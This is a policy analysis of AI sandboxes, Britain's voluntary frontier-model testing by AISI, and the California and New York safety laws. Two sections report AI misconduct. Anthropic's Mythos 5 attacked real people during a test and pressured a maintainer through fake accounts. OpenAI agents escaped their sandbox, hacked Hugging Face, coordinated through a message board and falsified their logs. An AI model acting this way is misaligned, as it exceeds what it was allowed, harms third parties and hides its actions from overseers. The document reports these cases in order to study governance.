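Britain has proposed a sandbox that would suspend far more regulation. In October 2025 the government asked for views on an AI Growth Lab, which would temporarily switch off or change particular rules so that companies could test AI products in real conditions. It suggested starting with health care, professional services, transport and robots in manufacturing. Either the government or individual regulators could run the lab, and the government would need new powers from Parliament to override existing laws.

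The proposal named areas that the lab would leave alone, including consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property, but it did not list every rule that the lab might suspend. These limits are reassuring but hard to apply, because many of the rules that slow down AI in hospitals exist for safety, and a company will naturally describe the one in its way as outdated paperwork. The person who decides which rules protect patients should not also be responsible for attracting the company.

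The government also wanted a quicker way to make successful changes permanent. This scheme has the most direct route of any from a test to a new rule, which could avoid the permanent exceptions that Canada's crypto platforms received but could also make a bad change permanent quickly. Whether the lab produces learning or only deregulation depends on officials setting the standard for success before the test begins and publishing the tests that fail.

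### Training frontier models

None of these sandboxes covers the training of frontier models. Each of Utah's agreements applies to a particular product and its users. Utah legislators did consider a bill that, according to the Better Utah Institute, would have required the largest frontier labs to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state's AI office. BillTrack50 lists what appears to be the same bill among those that failed in March 2026.

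Article 57 of the EU's AI Act mentions training, but national authorities run the sandboxes, and only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models. If a company used a Spanish sandbox to test a hiring tool built on a frontier model, Spain's regulators would still have no authority over the model itself. In 2025 the Commission proposed an EU-level sandbox, starting in 2028, for companies that build products on their own general-purpose models. This would come closer to overseeing the models, but the sandbox would still be for the products built on them.

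Sandboxes suit AI products better than AI training. A regulator can limit a prescription tool to 250 patients and watch what happens to them, whereas a training run has no users, and its dangers may appear only when the finished model is in use around the world. A frontier lab would also have little reason to join, because almost no country has a rule against training powerful models, so a sandbox would have little to suspend.

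## Britain: courting frontier labs while testing their models by consent

Unlike any sandbox, AISI tests frontier models themselves, often before their public release. No law obliges companies to cooperate, so British ministers depend on the goodwill of a few labs, most of them American. Ministers have also been asking some of those labs to expand in Britain.

### What the companies share

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded AISI in November 2023, the month he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Leading developers agreed there that governments could test new models before release, but some soon refused. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a committee of MPs found AISI could not get early access to some companies' models, and asked the next government to name those companies.

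Cooperation later improved. By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AISI examines what a model could help a criminal, such as a hacker, do and how well the company's safeguards hold up, then suggests fixes. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, ministers told MPs that its findings had led companies to change their models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

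AISI's access to models was at its best in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and shared it with very few outsiders. AISI was the only body outside the United States to get it early, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But AISI cannot make a company hand over a model, fix a fault or postpone a release, and it has no right to see models that a lab uses only internally. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change this. The Carnegie Endowment's comparison of AISI's work to crash-testing a car or trialling a drug therefore overstates AISI's power, because a carmaker cannot sell a new car until it has passed its tests.

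Outsiders often cannot tell which companies have cooperated. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The public is unlikely to hear of a refusal unless the company announces it or somebody leaks it.

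Parliament has the same difficulty. In November 2026 MPs asked Anthropic for the full version of a report by METR, which evaluates AI models, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's head for Britain and Ireland declined on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, explained that the missing passages could help rival developers, and accepted that leaving them out made METR's work hard to verify. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, asked the same day for a confidential copy.

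### A new name and an offer to Anthropic

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit to dangers such as cyber-attacks, weapons and crime, leaving out bias and free speech. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services.

Critics could reasonably see this as a softer line towards an industry that Britain was courting. A month earlier the science secretary, Peter Kyle, had launched a plan for AI-led growth, and Just Security complained that his talk of "blockers" to growth came straight from the technology industry. But AISI continued to cover risks from the models themselves, the subject that labs might like least. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle wrote to Parliament that risks might come from the models as well as from people misusing them.

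Britain made its most direct bid for a frontier lab in April 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Seeing an opportunity, British officials drew up proposals for Anthropic to expand in Britain, reportedly ranging from a larger London office to a second stock-market listing. Nothing made public about the offer concerned testing.

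That same month AISI found Mythos substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had assessed. Ministers repeated the finding publicly in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* and added AISI's estimate that frontier capabilities were now doubling every four months instead of every eight.

### The law that lapsed

Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. Kyle had promised to put the voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and make frontier labs release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. In June 2025 an MP asked whether the government would make testing before release compulsory. The minister replied in July that the government would bring forward AI legislation, but did not commit to compulsory tests, according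 to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

By March 2026 the government had changed its mind. The AI minister said that AISI did not need more legal powers, because the government could regulate quickly if something went wrong. Hersey (2026), in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*, linked the change to the new priority of building up Britain's own AI capabilities.

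In the autumn, Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, put this to lawyers. One said that Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer that trains on unlicensed material could be sued by the copyright owners but is not forbidden to train. The same lawyer found nothing in British law written specifically for frontier models.

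Narayan's argument also overlooks models that companies train in America and sell in Britain, which are mostly what AISI tests. It fits poorly with the government's plans to attract AI companies and build more data centres.

### Who AISI answers to

Andy Burnham became prime minister in summer 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had included AISI. Science policy moved to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Narayan began attending Cabinet as AI minister, with posts in that department and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. The Institute of Directors (2026) welcomed the promotion and hoped that AI would raise growth.

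It is less clear which department AISI now belongs to. In October its website still placed it in the abolished department. But Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that in September the Cabinet Office answered journalists' questions about AISI.

The Cabinet Office would be a better place for AISI than the business department, which exists partly to win investment. But MPs write to Narayan about both AI safety and the government's relations with AI companies, so one minister still handles both tasks. When Ireland's regulator had to promote banks as well as supervise them, its officials gave promotion more weight than the law required. AISI has no law that sets which task Narayan should put first.

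### Forty days in the autumn

The weakness of voluntary access became obvious in September 2026, when AISI missed the first of several models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations without giving it to AISI |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases its Astra model, which AISI tests that week |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
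| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies have tested them |
| 25 September | A British official confirms the report |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its request |

Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that this worried officials in Whitehall and at AISI. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

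Early reports treated this as the company's choice. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. Two weeks later, Politico's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with a White House request. The company declined to comment, but its announcement of Mythos 5.1 had mentioned coordinating with the US government to give more partners access.

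The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with allies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a serious reason, because a model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them first, and every extra organisation that holds the model adds another place it could leak from. But an American official also told Politico that the request applied "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos in the spring, or with its test of Astra in early September. The policy was probably newer than the official suggested, or the White House applied it unevenly.

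Washington had been taking more control of releases since June, when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Later that month it asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time it had asked an American lab to restrict a model before launch. By July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that the government was dictating which companies could use new models. The September request extended the same control to an ally's testers.

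After the September launches, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Anthropic's second missed test within a month. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It lasted 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1, although AISI tested Astra during that time.

Nobody has explained the reversal in public. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The decision was Washington's, though British diplomacy may have influenced it, or the American agencies may have finished their review. On 3 December a Foreign Office minister told MPs that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", without mentioning the interruption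 (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

Britain's courtship of Anthropic did not secure it early access to Mythos 5.1, even though the company had a London office and an agreement with the government, and British officials had invited it to expand only months before. A host country has little influence over a company when its researchers, its computers and the government with the most power over it are all in another country.

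### Reynolds's case against a law

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent tests before release should not become a legal duty. He said that if Britain required them, it might find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He added that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having players with no rules.

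The government's reasoning, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), is that the United States and China do most frontier development, so a British law would have limited effect. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes Reynolds as saying that it was not as easy as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. Reynolds is right, because a criminal abroad can attack a British hospital with a model never sold in Britain.

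Reynolds was talking about losing models that people in Britain use. Officials also worry that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American models, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Companies may be open with AISI because it cannot punish them. Some firms in the FCA's sandbox were similarly wary of an agency that also had enforcement officers.

The first worry depends on whether a lab would give up a market of nearly 70 million people to avoid a test it already accepts. This seems unlikely on cost alone, since a law would change little for a company that already shares its models. But a company might fear that other countries would follow Britain. Ten others have set up institutes like AISI, often with British help, and a lab that had to wait for eleven separate tests would release its models much later. Governments could also give a company contradictory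 orders. If Britain had banned untested models in September, Anthropic could not have released Claude Opus 5.5 there without defying the White House.

European experience gives Reynolds less support. The European Commission can test general-purpose models and seek fines from their makers, but OpenAI was still expanding in Dublin in October. The comparison is imperfect because the EU is a much larger market and doesn't require a government test before release. It does suggest that labs will put up with a regulator that has legal powers.

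The second worry looks weaker since the autumn, when AISI lost its access even though Britain had passed no law. Avoiding legislation may still keep companies friendly, but it did not protect AISI from the American government.

Reynolds also understates how much there is to regulate. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Its parent company is American, and much of the computing for its models happens abroad, but a British court could enforce a duty against a lab with thousands of staff and its leadership in the city.

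### Selling in Britain on British terms

Byrne answered that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. As with port inspection, Britain could decide which models its businesses and public services may buy without having to control what a company does abroad. The rule would cover the models that most British people and companies use.

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wants to bar untested models. In September she wrote to Narayan about several OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test in July, and asked whether voluntary commitments were enough (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A bar would give AISI far more power than a fine would, because a company that refused a test would lose its British sales. It would also make Reynolds's fear more realistic, since Britain would cut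 off its own access whenever a lab or Washington held a model back from testing.

A weaker duty would avoid much of this. Parliament could let companies release a model on schedule but require them to give AISI access within a fixed time, or at the latest on the day of release. Under this rule, AISI would have lost some of its head start in September but kept its right to test, and British customers would not have had to wait for two governments to settle an argument.

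OpenAI, one of the companies that Reynolds fears losing, has called for a law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for AI safety legislation in the same week that Reynolds spoke, including a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, according to White's letter. Companies may favour laws that bind their rivals equally and that they expect to help write, so this support for legislation doesn't show that they would accept Onwurah's. But it makes it harder to argue that any law at all would drive them away. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, also wanted testing before release to become the norm.

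Campaigners have gone much further. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a bill in September that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. Backbench bills rarely become law without the government's help.

For supporters of legislation, adding a clause on AI companies to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would be quicker than passing a new AI bill. The cyber bill, already before Parliament, updates the security duties of essential services and the digital firms they rely on. After Mythos appeared, a parliamentarian asked whether the government would change the bill because of what frontier models could do to software. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that the minister began by praising AISI's early access to the model.

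A clause in a cyber-security law could sensibly require labs to protect their systems and report serious incidents. AISI would then learn of more failures, as California's officials did once companies had to report collisions. But a duty to report incidents would not require labs to submit models for testing beforehand. Unless the clause expressly gave AISI a right to test, Anthropic could still have withheld Mythos 5.1, as it did.

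### The Manchester Compact

Burnham is trying to solve the problem of acting alone by persuading other countries to act together. On 30 November he called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. AISI will publish proposals for international technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

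The plan addresses the right problem, because an agreement that all bidders stay strict would remove the temptation, seen in the worked example, to win a laboratory by being lax. It also needs American participation more than any other country's. The American government kept its labs' models from British testers in September, so it may not promise independent checks in 2027. If it does, it may mean checks by its own agencies.

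Britain would be asking other countries for independent checks that it does not itself require. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, which makes sense if a domestic law would spoil the negotiations. But if Britain already had such a law, it could show other countries what the checks cost and whether any lab had left.

### Investment, dependence or Washington?

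Ministers may have dropped the law to attract investment, because Britain depends on American models, or because the American government objected. These explanations overlap but lead to different predictions.

If investment was the main reason, ministers would probably have softened whatever might deter a company from building or hiring in Britain. Some evidence supports this. The government was planning an AI Growth Lab to suspend rules for companies around the time its promise of legislation faded, and OpenAI's pause of the Stargate UK data-centre project in April 2026 reminded ministers that companies can change their minds. But no company is known to have made its investment conditional on AISI staying voluntary, and Reynolds didn't mention investment in his main argument, though a business minister might be expected to.

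Dependence fits his argument much better. If dependence is the reason, a government would avoid a law even if no lab ever opened an office in the country, because it fears losing the product. Britain's spending shows that ministers take this dependence seriously. In June 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI, with £500 million for companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. Ministers have little reason to exaggerate Britain's weakness, so Reynolds is probably sincere when he admits to it. He may also find it less embarrassing than admitting to pressure from Washington.

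Most of the public evidence of American pressure on Britain concerns trade. In September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit, the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. It included a partnership between AISI and its American counterpart and favoured AI policies that promote innovation, but it would take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade agreement. In December the Americans suspended it, reportedly out of frustration with British policies such as food standards and the tax on large technology companies' revenue.

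The suspension had no known connection with AI testing, but it showed ministers that Washington would withhold cooperation on technology to win an unrelated dispute. A British law aimed almost entirely at American companies would be an obvious next target. This may have discouraged legislation without any American official asking ministers to hold back.

Pressure alone does not explain the timing, though. In July 2025, six months into Trump's second term, ministers were still promising a law. By December 2026 the White House had let AISI back in, and Trump's new AI task force had announced that developers must report security incidents. Reynolds could have read this as permission to legislate, but he still refused.

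Of the three, dependence on American models best explains why ministers now oppose a legal duty. Pressure from Washington makes that dependence more dangerous, because the American government has shown twice in one year that it can cut off the supply. Investment probably explains the government's tone, and its eagerness to please Anthropic in April, better than it explains the missing law. Britain would depend on the same models and fear the same American reaction even if it had never courted a lab. The hosting bid may have made ministers less willing to use what power they had over the labs, but there is little evidence that it caused the law to lapse.

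### Critical findings and the charge of capture

Since the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) does not appear to have spared the labs embarrassment, as a captured institute would be expected to. During a test of hacking ability that July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attack did no real-world harm but calls the incident serious.

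AISI's researchers then recreated the test in simulation to find out why the model had done this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of a simulation. More worryingly, it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially marked in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers urged testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation.

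AISI published these findings on 23 October, 12 days after the press reported that its access had been restored. A timid institute would have waited or kept them private. The report also drew attention to AISI's own failure, because its test environment had let the model reach real people.

Some of AISI's other alarming findings are weaker evidence of its independence. In December it reported that two OpenAI models had broken its hardest hacking test. OpenAI already classed Astra as a critical cyber-security risk, so AISI was confirming what the company had said. A lab may welcome an official finding that its model is powerful, as long as it can also claim to be careful. Findings that safeguards fail or that a model ignores limits are more damaging to the company, and the Mythos 5 report is in this category.

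The government will not say which models AISI is testing, so outsiders cannot tell from the published findings whether AISI has softened a report or never written one. AISI was also slow to face questions. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request to meet in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away. AISI may only have been busy that summer, when it had a security incident and its department was abolished.

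The clearest sign of industry influence is outside AISI. Matt Clifford advised Sunak on the Bletchley summit and wrote the growth plan that Kyle launched in 2025. In 2026 he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. On 31 July officials learned that he intended to take a job at Anthropic. In August they agreed safeguards that would let him remain chair, including his withdrawal from decisions that could benefit the company.

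The public heard about the job only on 2 September, and Clifford resigned as chair four days later. McDonald (2026), the science minister, then agreed that Clifford could stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. During that time, ARIA could not form partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight. Byrne, the committee chair, asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public posts and large technology companies, and wanted it to publish the advice behind the decision.

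Wei and colleagues list this kind of move as a mechanism of capture, but they say capture also requires an outcome that harms the public and a link between the move and that outcome. ARIA does not test or regulate models, and no decision that favoured Anthropic has come to light. However, officials were content to manage a conflict of interest in private for a month, and changed course only after it became public.

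The lack of a law is the one outcome that might harm the public, and there is no evidence that a company asked for it. AISI's supervision has not grown laxer, because it never had the power to supervise. It has learned a great deal from its access, and has used some of that knowledge to help labs fix problems and to warn British businesses, but ministers have not turned any of it into a legal duty. Even without such a duty, ministers could have AISI publish, soon after each major release, whether it tested the model beforehand and, if not, who prevented it. Parliament would then not have to rely on leaks to newspapers to learn about refusals.

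## California and New York: regulating labs that are already there

Britain's business secretary fears that his country would lose access to foreign models if it passed a law. California already has the companies other governments are bidding for, and it risks losing them. In June 2025 the Governor of California (2025) counted 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies in the state.

### The threat to leave

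In the summer of 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. It would have required frontier labs to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, pay for an outside audit every year and keep a way to shut a model down. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. According to CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation*, the industry commonly argued at the time that state rules might encourage companies to develop elsewhere.

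Eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, calling the dangers "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not base the veto on the risk of companies leaving. But a year later he signed a law that also covers only the largest models, so the bill's narrow coverage was probably not his main objection.

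OpenAI had already threatened to leave the EU in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might do so if it could not comply with the coming AI Act. By October 2026 it was hiring in Dublin. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked him to imagine the Space Race if regulation had slowed California's aerospace industry, and wrote that the state must remain "the engine of US economic competitiveness". Its concern here was that the US would lose to China, wherever in the country the labs were.

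In 2026 OpenAI began asking for national rules, but it still worried about regulatory arbitrage between countries. Lehane (2026), writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said a federal law should avoid "driving innovation overseas". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes shared global standards as the remedy.

### What California passed instead

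After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who proposed an approach they called "trust but verify". Companies know most about their models, so they design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and the state checks what they claim. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this as a way to gather evidence. It argues that regulating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected, so the first law should help officials find out what the risks are.

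Wiener's second bill, SB 53, took this approach and became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The state sets no standard for these practices, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the approach "very light-touch". But the company must follow its framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model.

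About every three months, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use only internally. AISI has no right to receive even a summary of this kind.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

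### What the drafts lost

The committee's analysis lists the changes Wiener made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". He dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer. Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of internal models. Several kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.

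The amendments also removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The final bill protects only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents, so it might not protect an engineer on another team who noticed a danger. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traced the narrower coverage to late amendments.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless Wiener amended it. Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

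This is much better evidence of industry influence than any that has emerged about Britain's missing law, because the legislature's own staff recorded which provisions were cut and why. It is weaker evidence about the effect of competition to host labs, because the analysis does not mention companies leaving, and lobbyists can win amendments without threatening to move.

Illinois, where no leading frontier lab has its headquarters, offers a rough comparison. Its frontier law, SB 315, requires independent checks of what companies disclose, a provision California had dropped. This difference would be expected if hosting labs made states cautious about regulating them. But Illinois acted in 2026, when the dangers looked more real and OpenAI was no longer resisting state laws, so timing may explain it instead.

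### New York's version

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. An early draft covered companies that had spent at least $100 million training a model, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Before signing the Act that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought the Act close to California's law.

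| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Registration | None | By 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
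| Can the public request the reports? | No | No |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

New York has been building an office to run the law. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January to register, so nobody can yet judge how strictly New York will supervise them. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the incident reports will be exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may never be able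 to judge how strict the supervision is.

Hochul also launched an AI research centre at the State University of New York's Binghamton campus, with $55 million in funding (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)). According to *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* (Daws, 2026), part of the centre's job is to test frontier systems independently. The RAISE Act mainly requires labs to register, publish and report, and none of these duties gives the centre a right to a model before release. It may have to rely on voluntary access, as AISI does, or test models already on sale.

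### The hack that nobody had to report

California's law faced its first real test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. It told the models to hack, but only inside an isolated network. They found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected that network to the outside, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI concluded that the models were looking for the answers to the hacking test.

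About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reported. Agents also falsified parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own experiment.

OpenAI did not have to report the attack to California. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold". SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not false logs, so a stricter official might have questioned whether the evaluation exemption applied.

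An earlier draft of SB 53 might have covered the attack, but an amendment limited reports to incidents causing actual harm. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered it. Nobody can know how either would have worked in practice, but this case comes close to meeting Wei and colleagues' narrower definition of capture.

The public learned what happened from Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators OpenAI chose to let in. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked. If the law had required OpenAI to undergo audits, the company would have had less control over such terms.

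Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state will publish its first annual summary of incidents in 2027, without naming companies.

### California tightens its rules

The attack changed the politics within weeks. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In the September post, Lehane claims that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 but does not mention its earlier opposition.

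One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could become a "moat" for OpenAI because smaller rivals could less easily pay for the staff and monitoring required. OpenAI itself argued in 2025 that young firms, unlike large ones, often cannot absorb such costs. The revenue threshold partly addresses this objection, as long as legislators keep it.

In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). He also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for outside organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a public register of AI auditors.

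The resulting report, published on 18 November, goes much further. It recommends that the state set minimum safety standards itself, require independent tests throughout a model's development and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Most of these recommendations would need new laws, which the industry will have another chance to amend.

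People move easily between the state, the labs and the research groups that advise on the law. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. These moves show how few people know the subject well, but they aren't evidence that anyone shaped the advice to suit a future employer. The detailed rules the paper covers will still determine how much companies have to disclose.

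### Has anyone left?

OpenAI, which made the threat most often, was still a San Francisco company in July 2026. In his two long posts on regulation that year, Lehane complained about inconsistent state laws but named no lab that had moved its headquarters or research, or held back a model, because of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Given its interest in the argument, OpenAI would probably have used such an example if it had one. But companies rarely explain where they decided not to expand, and California's law has been in force for less than a year.

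The more serious limitation is that California softened the law before finding out whether labs would carry out their threat to leave. If labs stay under SB 53, that does not show they would have stayed under SB 1047.

Labs would gain little by moving, because these laws apply to companies wherever they are based. New York expects OpenAI and Anthropic to register, although both have their headquarters in California. A lab that moved to Texas would still have to comply with New York's law to keep doing business in New York. Uber, by contrast, could avoid California's permit rules for its test cars by trucking them to Arizona.

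Staying also costs little. For a company at the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The large labs were already publishing safety frameworks and reports on new models, and SB 53 lets a company use an existing report to meet its reporting duty. The expensive precautions are the ones OpenAI chose to adopt after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said these precautions had caused great cost and delay to its research.

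Staff may matter more than any of this, because a laboratory that left would have to persuade its researchers to come too, and many of them want stricter rules. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for slower development. Anthropic and OpenAI employees have given Wiener's campaign for Congress hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of support.

By the test Konisky borrowed from Kathryn Harrison, California would suffer badly if the labs left, but their threat to leave over a law like SB 53 is not very credible. Legislators may still have believed such a threat in 2024.

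### Overriding the states

Companies that cannot escape a state law by moving can ask Congress to override it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in a budget bill. Supporters argued that without the ban America would lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

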